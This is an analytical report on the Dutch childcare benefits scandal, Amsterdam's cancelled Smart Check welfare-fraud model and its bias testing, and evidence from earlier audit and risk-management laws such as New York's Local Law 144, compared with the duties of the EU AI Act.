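Estimates of how many parents were wrongly accused range from about 26,000 to nearly 35,000. Most were migrants or the children of migrants, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), which reproduces an investigation by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Families went into debt, and some fell into poverty. The Dutch government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

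The model can't account for most of the benefits scandal, although people often describe it as a scandal about an algorithm. At 100 applications a month, the model would have selected about 7,000 for checks between 2013 and October 2018, and some of those checks must have cleared the parent. The number may be higher, since the office also said it aimed to check every application with a score above 0.8. Some of the false accusations date from before the model existed. A separate anti-fraud team also targeted childcare agencies it suspected of organising fraud, and parents who used those agencies came under suspicion.

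Families were ruined mostly by the repayment demands that followed a check. If a parent could not account for part of the childcare costs, the office reclaimed the benefit for the whole year. A mother who had received €15,000 and lacked proof of a €500 payment could owe the full €15,000. The highest administrative court accepted this interpretation of the law until October 2019. The National Ombudsman had already called the office's approach disproportionately harsh in 2017, and a government advisory committee later found that the office had knowingly overstepped the limits of enforcement. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee concluded in its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed ministers, the courts and parliament itself as well as the tax authority.

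Without the nationality indicator, the model would have selected a different 100 applications each month, and the same rule would have applied to those parents. So an expert was only partly right to tell the EU's rights agency that officials would probably have abandoned the system if they had considered fundamental rights. They would have had good reason to drop the indicator, and perhaps the model. An assessor who had to describe the harm from a wrong selection might also have noted that a small gap in the paperwork could cost a family a year's benefit, but assessing the model could not have changed the recovery rules.

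### Amsterdam's Smart Check

In Amsterdam, a caseworker screens each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can request bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong. The city wanted to use a model, Smart Check, for the first screening so that investigators would investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of their investigations. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year and thought the model could keep up to 125 people a year out of debt collection.

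Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains how the model worked. The city chose an "explainable boosting machine", which largely adds up separate contributions from each piece of information, so staff can see, for example, how much an applicant's savings raised her score. The model used 15 pieces of information, including previous benefits, assets and the number of registered addresses. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and the designers avoided postcodes because these can reveal ethnic origin. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to the investigators.

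The model learned from about 3,400 earlier investigations, which caused two problems. Caseworkers had chosen whom to investigate, so the model could pick up their prejudices. More than half of the training cases were also labelled "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 percent of people. For example, if a model catches 70 percent of the applications that need investigation and wrongly flags 30 percent of the rest, 70 percent of its flags are correct when half of all applications need investigation. When only 7 percent do, about 15 percent of its flags are correct, so investigators spend most of their time on applications that don't need it.

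### Advice for and against

The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project. The city also carried out a data protection assessment, the Dutch human rights assessment (FRAIA) and an ethics assessment, according to *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's official public entry in the Algorithm Register. Three employees in turn would handle a flagged application before the city could reject it, and staff were trained not to rely too much on the model.

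The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included welfare recipients and representatives of interest groups, disagreed. The team first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, and two more meetings did not persuade it. In March 2022 it advised the city to stop the experiment because it affected citizens' fundamental rights. The council argued that processing every applicant's data in this way was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. It also objected to the use of age as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control.

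The argument about the 3 percent is weaker than it looks because caseworkers already examined every application. The city could reply that a better screening method would spare honest applicants an investigation, but nobody yet knew whether the model was better.

The team removed age and some other variables, then continued the project. The city's research platform, openresearch.amsterdam, presents this as a success for citizen participation because the council's advice improved the model. The advice did improve the choice of variables, but the council had advised against building the system, and the city treated its objections as suggestions for improving the design.

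### Bias tests and reweighting

Before it could test for bias, the city had to choose a definition of fairness. Lighthouse Reports obtained results for the first version of the model that show how much depended on the choice:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group that the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of the group that it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
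| Share it flagged among people who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of its flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was biased against foreigners on the first three measures and against Dutch people on the last. The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly over each group as a whole.

Under that choice, the city would count the model as fair if it wrongly flagged 15 percent of all Dutch applicants and 15 percent of all foreign applicants. But the figures imply that about 53 percent of the Dutch applicants in this data did not need investigation, compared with 40 percent of the foreign applicants. Among those who did not need investigation, the model would therefore be flagging 28 percent of the Dutch applicants and 37 percent of the foreign ones. As with the essay software, no useful model could meet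 every definition of fairness at once.

The team then ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Non-Dutch applicants were about 30 percent more likely than Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, men were 14 percent more likely than women, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers and found that they more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

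To correct the model, the team changed how much each training case counted. Among cases with real errors, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western nationality. It did the reverse among cases without errors. After retraining, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared, and internal tests suggested the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers.

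But the gap between groups in the share of flags that were wrong grew. The model had also been harder on full-time parents from the start, and reweighting made this worse. The city did not notice because it had not tested how the model treated parents. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned in early 2023 that equal results for migrants as a whole could still hide unfair treatment of, for example, migrant women. He thought no amount of adjustment could solve this.

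### The live pilot

The city piloted Smart Check on real applicants in 2023, from April to August according to its research platform, or between June and August according to Lighthouse Reports. The model processed nearly 1,600 applications, and this time a flag could lead to an investigation.

According to the journalists, the model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that needed investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than foreigners. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold of 0.56 was too low, which the city could easily have fixed, but it has no similarly simple explanation for the reversed bias.

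The city's research platform gives a more favourable account, reporting that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives, and that the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts of performance can't both be right, and the pilot may not have been able to show which one is. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, which would have left the city with only earlier figures for comparison. The newspaper investigation, however, describes a person reviewing each application as well. The journalists also relied on totals that the city calculated for them, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results.

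The accounts of bias are easier to reconcile because the pilot was small. If the model wrongly flagged 10 percent of 800 women and 8.2 percent of 800 men, the women's rate would be 22 percent higher, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size. "Inconclusive" may therefore be a fair description of the results, though that is hardly reassuring when the system was already affecting people.

De Zwart advised the city in early November 2023 to end the project, because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city had not shown that it needed the model. The project team wanted about 12 more months of testing. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not be certain it would prevent discrimination. The elected city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000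 for Deloitte.

### What the AI Act would have brought to light

Both systems would probably count as high-risk under the AI Act. Each authority would be both provider and deployer, so it could not blame a supplier for missing information. The table matches the main stages of both cases to the Act's duties.

| Stage | Duty in the AI Act | What it would probably have revealed |
|---|---|---|
| The tax authority used nationality as an indicator | Article 10 (checks for bias in data) and Article 27 (FRIA) | Foreigners faced more checks even if they qualified |
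| Its staff did not know why the model had selected a case | Article 14 (human oversight) | Nobody could properly judge whether a score made sense |
| It reclaimed a full year's benefit | Article 27, but only as a description of the harm | How severe a wrong selection could be |
| Amsterdam trained its model on old investigations | Article 10 | The training cases differed greatly from normal applications |
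| It tested the model before the pilot | Article 9(6) to (8) | The bias against non-Western applicants |
| It reweighted the data | Article 9(2) and (5) (reducing and re-evaluating risks) | The worse results for parents, if the city had tested for them |
| It ran the live pilot | Article 60 (real-world testing) or Article 72 (monitoring in use) | The extra flags and the possible bias against women |
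| It consulted the Participation Council | No binding duty | Nothing |

The Act would have made the most difference at the tax authority, where almost any honest check would have found the nationality indicator. Amsterdam already did most of what the Act will require, but Article 60 generally requires informed consent from the people in a real-world test. Smart Check screened all incoming applications, according to Lighthouse Reports, whereas Article 60 would have let applicants refuse. A city could avoid this rule by putting the model straight into service, but it would first have to meet all the high-risk duties.

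Smart Check ended because the alderman required confidence that the model did not discriminate, and the result was inconclusive. The Act also would not have set that standard. Under Article 9, a less cautious city could have set a threshold that an inconclusive result would pass.

### Whether a process can reject a purpose

On one reading, the process worked in Amsterdam. The city looked for bias, found it, tried to remove it, tested the result on a limited number of people and gave up within months. The tax authority, by contrast, used nationality for at least two and a half years and misinformed the regulator about it. Amsterdam also learned that its caseworkers were biased, which it might never have measured otherwise.

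The Participation Council, which represents the people Smart Check was meant to assess, told the city to stop in March 2022, before the first bias results came in. The city continued for another 20 months and used the model on real applicants before ending the project, as the council had wanted. Anke van der Vliet, a member of the council, said the possibility of discrimination was "precisely one of the reasons" it had opposed the pilot. Advocates for welfare recipients wanted the city to address the rising cost of living and its own distrust of applicants. De Zwart suggested using an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

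The tests usefully showed that the model was not good enough, but they did not address the council's objection. If the pilot had found equal error rates, the city would presumably have kept Smart Check, and the council would still have considered it disproportionate. Article 9 of the AI Act has the same limitation because it starts from the provider's intended purpose. A provider can find that a system is too risky for its purpose, but the procedure does not require the provider to ask whether the purpose is worth pursuing.

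The Dutch human rights assessment covers necessity and alternatives, and Amsterdam completed one but still went ahead with Smart Check. Adding a question about purpose to a form is therefore not enough. Someone with the authority to reject the system has to take the answer seriously, preferably before a team has spent years on it. The elected city council could have done this, but it learned of Smart Check only in March 2023, the month officials had scheduled for the pilot. Council member Elisabeth IJmker felt that the city was informing the council and not asking it to decide. Rathenau Instituut's *Algoritmes afwegen* (2022), advice to the Dutch parliament, had already urged politicians, policymakers and the agencies that use profiling algorithms to weigh them up properly.

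Courts can also reject a system, as a court in The Hague did in February 2020 when it ruled against SyRI, a national system for detecting welfare fraud. *Digital welfare fraud detection and the Dutch SyRI judgment* (2025) explains that the court found the SyRI legislation did not strike a fair balance between fraud detection and privacy. The Participation Council wanted this kind of judgement, but a court makes it only if someone sues, and usually after the system exists.

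There is a case against giving a body like the Participation Council a veto. The council represented the people with the most to lose, but not taxpayers or residents who needed the money lost to errors. The project's manager doubted that it would ever have approved Smart Check. If the city had stopped in March 2022, it would not have had the results that revealed its caseworkers' bias. A reasonable compromise would be to require a public vote by elected politicians before development continues if such a council objects. Amsterdam's present guidance, openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, does not require such a vote. It tells project teams to be clear from the start about what they will do with citizens' input, and accepts that some decisions will go against that input.

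### After Smart Check

Amsterdam went back to caseworkers, whose decisions the city's own tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called this a decision in itself. The Pulitzer Center article notes that the city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times. The city also abolished the Participation Council, the group that had objected most clearly. The city executive proposed this on 12 December 2023, about two weeks after the alderman stopped the pilot, according to Gemeente Amsterdam's *intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024). There is no sign that the two decisions were connected.

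The national government halted projects that searched whole neighbourhoods for benefits fraud after journalists reported that such tools had little or no legal basis (Lighthouse Reports, 2024). Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* revealed that some of these projects had used the tax authority's childcare model to flag suspicious addresses, well beyond the model's original purpose. In 2026 the Netherlands still has a state secretary responsible for redress to the affected parents.

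The rules behind the models matter as much as before. Amsterdam blamed national welfare law for creating distrust and forcing cities to punish people. That may be partly true, but cities have some discretion, and *Verzamelbrief Participatiewet zomer 2026* (2026), a government letter to parliament, reports that the Labour Inspectorate found municipalities did not always use it when handling welfare applications.

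Other cities still struggle to follow their own procedures for algorithms. Gemeente Utrecht's *Verantwoord omgaan met algoritmes* (2025), an audit summary, reports that staff applied the city's guidelines inconsistently and mostly did not follow up on or monitor the risks they had identified. The auditors recommended making ethics assessments less optional. Amsterdam, unusually, has published enough for outsiders to check its results. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that independent evaluations of public-sector AI in use remain rare.

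## What followed when earlier laws required risk management or audits

Governments required companies to plan for risks or have their work audited long before the AI Act, and researchers have measured some of the results. New York City's law on hiring software is the closest match to the Act. Pollution and workplace safety laws deal with very different harms, but researchers have better data on them because people can count injuries and weigh chemicals.

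### Why a duty to plan might work

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes three ways to regulate a company. A government can prescribe a technology, such as a chimney filter. It can limit the result, such as the amount of smoke. Or it can require the company to plan how to reduce the harm and let the company choose the measures. This last approach is called management-based regulation, and Article 9 of the AI Act fits the description.

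One of their examples is American meat inspection. Government inspectors used to check carcasses by looking at them and smelling them, which doesn't reveal bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture told meat and poultry companies to list the hazards at each stage of production, find the points where they could control them and set a limit for each point, such as a minimum cooking temperature. Companies must also monitor those limits, correct any failures and keep records. As under Article 9, each company chooses its own limits and doesn't need approval for its plan. But inspectors can take their own samples of the meat, and a company that ships contaminated meat breaks the rules even if its plan looks good.

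Coglianese and Lazer see several advantages in this approach. Companies know more about their own processes than officials do and can look for cheaper or better solutions, and their staff may find rules more reasonable if the company wrote them. The approach suits industries in which companies differ a lot and regulators can't easily measure the results. High-risk AI meets both conditions, since one technical rule would hardly suit both border control and CV screening, and most wrongly rejected applicants never learn of the error.

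The second condition also creates a problem, because officials who can't measure the results will struggle to tell a good plan from a bad one. Coglianese and Lazer recognise that "good management" is ambiguous, and conclude that regulators have to intervene at several stages of a company's work. A law that leaves planning to companies therefore may not save the government much effort.

### How paperwork can replace substance

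The sociologist Lauren Edelman studied how employers responded to US civil rights law, which banned discrimination but was vague about what employers had to do. Many created equal opportunity offices, written policies and complaint procedures. Some of these helped employees, while others did little except make the employer look fair. Edelman also found that judges began to treat these measures as evidence of compliance without examining whether they worked, so employers' own idea of compliance influenced what the law meant.

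The same thing could happen with Article 9 because it doesn't define acceptable risk. Companies and standards committees will decide much of what the term means in practice. A market surveillance authority would repeat the judges' mistake if it accepted a complete risk file as proof that the risk was acceptable.

The accounting scholar Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often can't examine the work itself, so they examine the organisation's system for controlling it, and organisations learn to produce whatever auditors can check. For example, a school could prove that every teacher had attended a course on overseeing essay-scoring software without finding out whether any of them caught wrong scores. Most of the risk management checks that Buscemi and colleagues derived from the AI Act have this weakness.

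Edelman and Power give reasons to distrust orderly compliance records, but they don't show that planning is useless. A company that has to list its hazards may find one it didn't know about, even if its managers only wanted to satisfy the inspector.

### Pollution plans without targets

In the 1990s, 14 American states required factories to review their use of toxic chemicals and plan how to reduce pollution. The factories had to set their own goals, and the states did not impose strict reductions. Factories in other states had no such duty, and *Are management-based regulations effective* (Bennear, 2007) used this difference as a natural experiment to test whether planning works.

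The study covered just over 31,000 factories and used the Toxics Release Inventory, a national register of the chemicals that factories report releasing. According to EPA's *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure* (2004), a progress report on the project, factories with a planning duty reduced their total releases more than the others did and were more likely to take steps to prevent pollution at its source. This is encouraging for Article 9, because the factories seem to have changed their practices even though nobody gave them a target.

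The progress report gives neither the size of the reduction nor its duration. Duration matters for the AI Act because the Act requires providers to keep repeating their risk management. A factory may find a leaking valve and a wasteful solvent when it writes its first plan, but nothing new by its fifth. The benefit could last longer for AI because changing a model or finding new customers creates new risks, but only if the provider doesn't just copy last year's assessment.

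The comparison has weaknesses too. The states chose whether to pass these laws, and those that did may have put pressure on polluters in other ways at the same time. Factories also report their own releases, and they have to report a chemical only if they use more than a certain amount of it. Suppose the threshold is 10,000 pounds a year, and a factory that uses 10,100 pounds releases 500 pounds into the air. If it cuts its use to 9,900 pounds, it may still release about 490 pounds, but its reported releases fall to zero.

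Another paper from the same project examined this effect in Massachusetts and found that it could account for up to 40 percent of the state's reported decline. That figure covers the whole decline in one state, so it doesn't cancel Bennear's result, but it makes the reported figures less trustworthy. *The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* adds that closer monitoring could make reported releases rise or fall, depending on whether regulators can verify the reports. A factory that expects a check may pollute less, or it may just start reporting honestly.

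### Certified safety management

OHSAS 18001 was a voluntary standard for managing health and safety at work. Like the draft standard prEN 18228, it required companies to run certain processes but didn't set a maximum number of injuries. A company that met the requirements could get a certificate to show its customers.

Certified companies may well have fewer injuries than others, but this doesn't prove that the standard works, because companies that are already safe have less trouble getting a certificate. Suppose a factory has four injuries per 100 workers in the year before certification and three in the year after. Over the same period, injuries at similar factories without a certificate fall from five to four. The certificate correctly identifies the safer factory, but it doesn't seem to have made the factory any safer, since injuries fell by the same amount at the uncertified ones.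 To find out whether certification improves safety, researchers have to compare the changes in injury rates as well as the rates themselves.

Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024), in *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations*, explain that it was largely unknown whether certificates like this one meant better safety, because the standards cover only processes and procedures. A fair test needs injury figures from outside the certification process. An earlier version of the research, *Do Management System Standards Indicate Superior Performance*, combined records from some of the world's largest certification companies with injury data from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics.

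At six Iranian companies with a combined 66 years of records, injuries were not significantly lower in the years when the companies held the certificate. Six companies are too few to rule out a benefit, but their records show that the certificate does not guarantee fewer injuries.

A voluntary certificate can help customers choose a safer supplier even if it doesn't change how suppliers behave. The AI Act lacks this advantage because its process is compulsory. Every lawful hiring tool will have a risk management system and a CE mark, so a supermarket chain can't use either to pick the most careful provider. To be useful, the Act therefore has to change what providers do.

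### Random inspections

The strongest evidence in this field concerns inspections. California's workplace safety inspectors chose some of their visits at random, so Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) could analyse them almost like a medical trial in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*. They compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not inspected. The Department of Labor's review of the research, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, notes that they compared changes over time in the two groups, so a workplace that was always safer than its match wouldn't distort the result.

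Levine (2012) told a committee of the US Congress that the inspected workplaces had 9 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower workers' compensation costs. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales, wages or employment, or made companies more likely to fail.

Random selection rules out the objection that inspectors might have visited workplaces that were about to improve anyway. But the study can't separate the effect of the visits from the effect of any fines and orders that followed. It also compares inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, so it doesn't measure the effect of planning alone. California already required employers to have a written injury prevention programme, which suggests that inspections reduced injuries beyond whatever the programmes had achieved.

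Inspections might not work as well for AI. A safety inspector can see that a saw has no guard and order the employer to fix it, but an inspector checking a CV-screening tool can find discrimination only by testing the tool or reanalysing its results.

Safety inspectors can also use injury rates to decide which workplaces to visit. Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections* describes a later trial by the same researchers, which covered a federal programme that sends inspectors to workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. No comparable figure exists for hiring tools or exam software, so an AI authority would have to rely mainly on complaints, incident reports and news stories to choose its targets.

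### New York's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 comes closest to testing what audits do for AI in hiring. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. An employer that uses an "automated employment decision tool" must hire an independent auditor every year to calculate how often the tool selects people of each sex and of each racial or ethnic group. The auditor then divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate, as in the 80 percent rule of thumb. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. But the city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using the tool.

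*Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) examined whether employers were publishing these audits. In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. The researchers verified what the students found and asked the employers to correct any mistakes. Eighteen of the employers had published an audit, and 13 had published a notice for applicants.

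These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool meets this test if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two supermarket chains could buy the same CV-screening tool, and only one would need an audit if the other decided that its recruiters gave more weight to experience than to the tool's score. Each employer decides for itself whether its tool meets the test and doesn't have to tell anyone what it decided.

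An employer that publishes nothing may therefore have no such tool, or have one that it considers exempt. It may also have never heard of the law, or be hiding a bad result. The share of employers in the study that complied with the duty to publish could be anywhere from under 5 percent, if all of the other 373 used a tool that the law covered, to 100 percent, if none of them did. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning that outsiders can't tell compliance from a violation.

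Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law didn't apply to them, which may or may not be true. One reported that it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, so the law changed at least one employer's behaviour. Whether applicants benefited depends on how fair that employer's recruiters are.

Most of the employers in the study hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students also didn't apply for jobs, so they would have missed notices that employers sent only to applicants.

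### What the published audits leave out

Employers also have a reason not to publish a bad audit. The city can fine them up to $1,500 a day for each violation, or about $550,000 a year, but publishing evidence of discrimination could lead to a more expensive lawsuit. Several auditors told researchers in a related study that clients had paid for an audit and then decided not to post it. Wright and colleagues also learned of an employer that had removed from its website an audit with two ratios below 80 percent, although they don't know why.

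This would help explain why the published results looked so good. Only nine of the 386 ratios the researchers found were below 80 percent. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, later collected 116 audits and found at least one ratio below 80 percent in 53 percent of them. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because an audit contains many ratios and needs only one below 80 percent to be counted in the 53 percent.

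The more serious problem is missing data. In 83 percent of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown, and the auditors left those applicants out of the ratios. Suppose a tool selects half of the white applicants and 50 of the 100 applicants known to be Black, which gives a ratio of 1. If another 100 applicants of unknown race are all Black and all rejected, the true selection rate for Black applicants is 25 percent and the ratio is 0.5. Gerchick and colleagues calculated this kind of worst case for each published ratio and found that 70 percent of the ratios could be below 0.8. They consider the worst case unlikely, and the share falls to 28 percent if the applicants with missing data resemble the others.

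Some auditors also used invented data, which the law allows when there isn't enough real data. At least one generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores are unrelated to race or sex, so such a test will usually find no bias even if the real tool is biased.

An audit can miss discrimination even when the data are complete and accurate if the auditor combines different jobs, as the law permits. Suppose two jobs each have 100 Black and 100 white applicants. The tool selects 60 percent of the white applicants for both jobs, but 40 percent of the Black applicants for the first job and 60 percent for the second. The combined rates are 60 and 50 percent, a ratio of 0.83, which passes even though the ratio for the first job is 0.67.

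*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in about 4 million real applications. The applicants had played online games from the company pymetrics, whose software recommended some applicants to 156 employers. Overall, it recommended 58.3 percent of white applicants and 52.5 percent of Black applicants, a ratio of 90 percent. But at 10.6 percent of individual positions, the ratio for Black applicants was below 80 percent and the gap was statistically significant. About a quarter of applications from Black people went to those positions.

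Fewer than half the applicants stated their race. The data also end in December 2022, before New York began enforcing its law, so they don't show what the law achieved. Still, pymetrics had tried to remove bias from each model, and its own researchers had found no cause for concern in the combined results. A provider under the AI Act could make the same mistake in good faith if it sought a larger sample by combining data from the many customers who use its tool. A less honest provider could combine the data to hide bias, which would be a form of risk hacking.

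### Enforcement that waits for complaints

New York City relied mainly on complaints to find violations of its AI hiring law. Applicants were unlikely to complain, since they often can't tell whether an employer used an AI tool, let alone whether the law covered it. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's summary of the findings, reports that 75 percent of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the responsible department.

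The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same audits. The department's staff had not used their own workbook for such reviews or consulted the city's technology office, so the difference probably had more to do with the quality of the review than with how well the violations were hidden. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, which include interviewing companies and having them demonstrate their tools where appropriate.

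Local Law 144 is therefore not a fair test of what well-enforced audits could do. It has produced new public data and may have made some employers think about whether they needed their software. But nobody can tell whether it has reduced discrimination. Employers choose which results to publish, some replaced the 2023 audit with the 2024 one at the same web address, and there is no central archive.

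### Data protection impact assessments

Data protection impact assessments should provide the most relevant European evidence, because EU law has required them since May 2018. Under Article 35 of the General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that plans a high-risk use of personal data must describe it, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, assess the risks to people and choose measures to address those risks. If the remaining risk is high, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the data protection authority before it starts.

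The privacy assessments that Blijden and colleagues evaluated in the Netherlands were generally better than the rights assessments, perhaps because organisations have had years of practice with privacy assessments and employ privacy specialists. In the Fundamental Rights Agency's interviews, organisations concentrated on data protection and overlooked other rights, which also suggests that a legal duty can influence what organisations pay attention to.

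But a good assessment doesn't necessarily reduce harm. The Dutch evaluators examined documents and didn't track what happened to the people whose data the organisations used. Amsterdam completed a data protection assessment for Smart Check, then tested a model that may have discriminated against women.

The effect on harm would be hard to measure even with ample funding. The duty took effect throughout the EU on the same day, so there are no unaffected member states to use for comparison, whereas some US states had no pollution-planning requirement. Organisations don't have to publish their assessments, and the people who know most about a project that an assessment stopped have little reason to publicise it. The AI Act will be difficult to evaluate for similar reasons.

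### How the AI Act compares

The AI Act avoids one of New York's main mistakes. Wright and colleagues recommended that such laws apply based on a system's purpose, not on how much weight an employer says it gives to the result. Annex III does this for hiring tools. Providers that use the Article 6(3) filter must also register their systems, so an authority can find and challenge many of their decisions. But a provider that considers its product to be outside Annex III, for example because it calls a ranking tool a "CV organiser", will not notify the authority.

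The Act does less well on measurable outcomes. Bennear could compare pounds of chemicals, and Levine and colleagues could compare injuries, but every provider under Article 9 chooses its own metrics and thresholds. One hiring company may report the gap in shortlisting rates and another the gap in error rates, so an authority can't add up the results or tell which company improved more. Harmonised standards could help by requiring a few common measures for each use, even if providers still chose their own thresholds.

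Incident reports won't fill this gap. Providers have to report a serious incident only once they become aware of it, so a company that monitors its system closely will probably report more incidents than one that doesn't. If reports of discrimination doubled in 2029, AI could have become more harmful, or providers could have become better at noticing discrimination. As with the factories, the numbers will be of little use unless authorities verify some of them.

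The Act allows inspection, but for most Annex III systems it comes only after the provider has assessed itself. Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities access to the provider's documentation and to its training and test data, so they can examine much more than a published summary. New York's experience suggests that this power will achieve little unless the authorities hire people who can reanalyse the data, and that they shouldn't wait for complaints before inspecting.

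Incentives may be the hardest part to fix. An employer that prevents injuries can save money on compensation, which gives it a reason to act on its safety plan even without inspections. The provider of a hiring tool saves little by treating women fairly, because the rejected women bear the harm and most will never sue. The Act's maximum fines are far higher than New York's, but a large fine deters a company only if it expects someone to find the violation.

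Employers in New York had to publish their audits, which gave them a reason to hide bad results or avoid the audit altogether. Under the AI Act, a provider gives its risk file to authorities on request but not to the public, so it has less to fear from recording a problem honestly. But researchers and journalists won't be able to check these files as Gerchick and colleagues checked New York's audits, so the authorities will have to do more of the checking.

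European authorities could copy California's random inspections at fairly low cost. They could select hiring tools at random from the EU database, test them, and compare their later results with those of the tools they didn't select. They would first need to require every provider to report the same measure, such as shortlisting rates for men and women in each type of job. The inspections might improve the tools, and the comparison would show whether they had.
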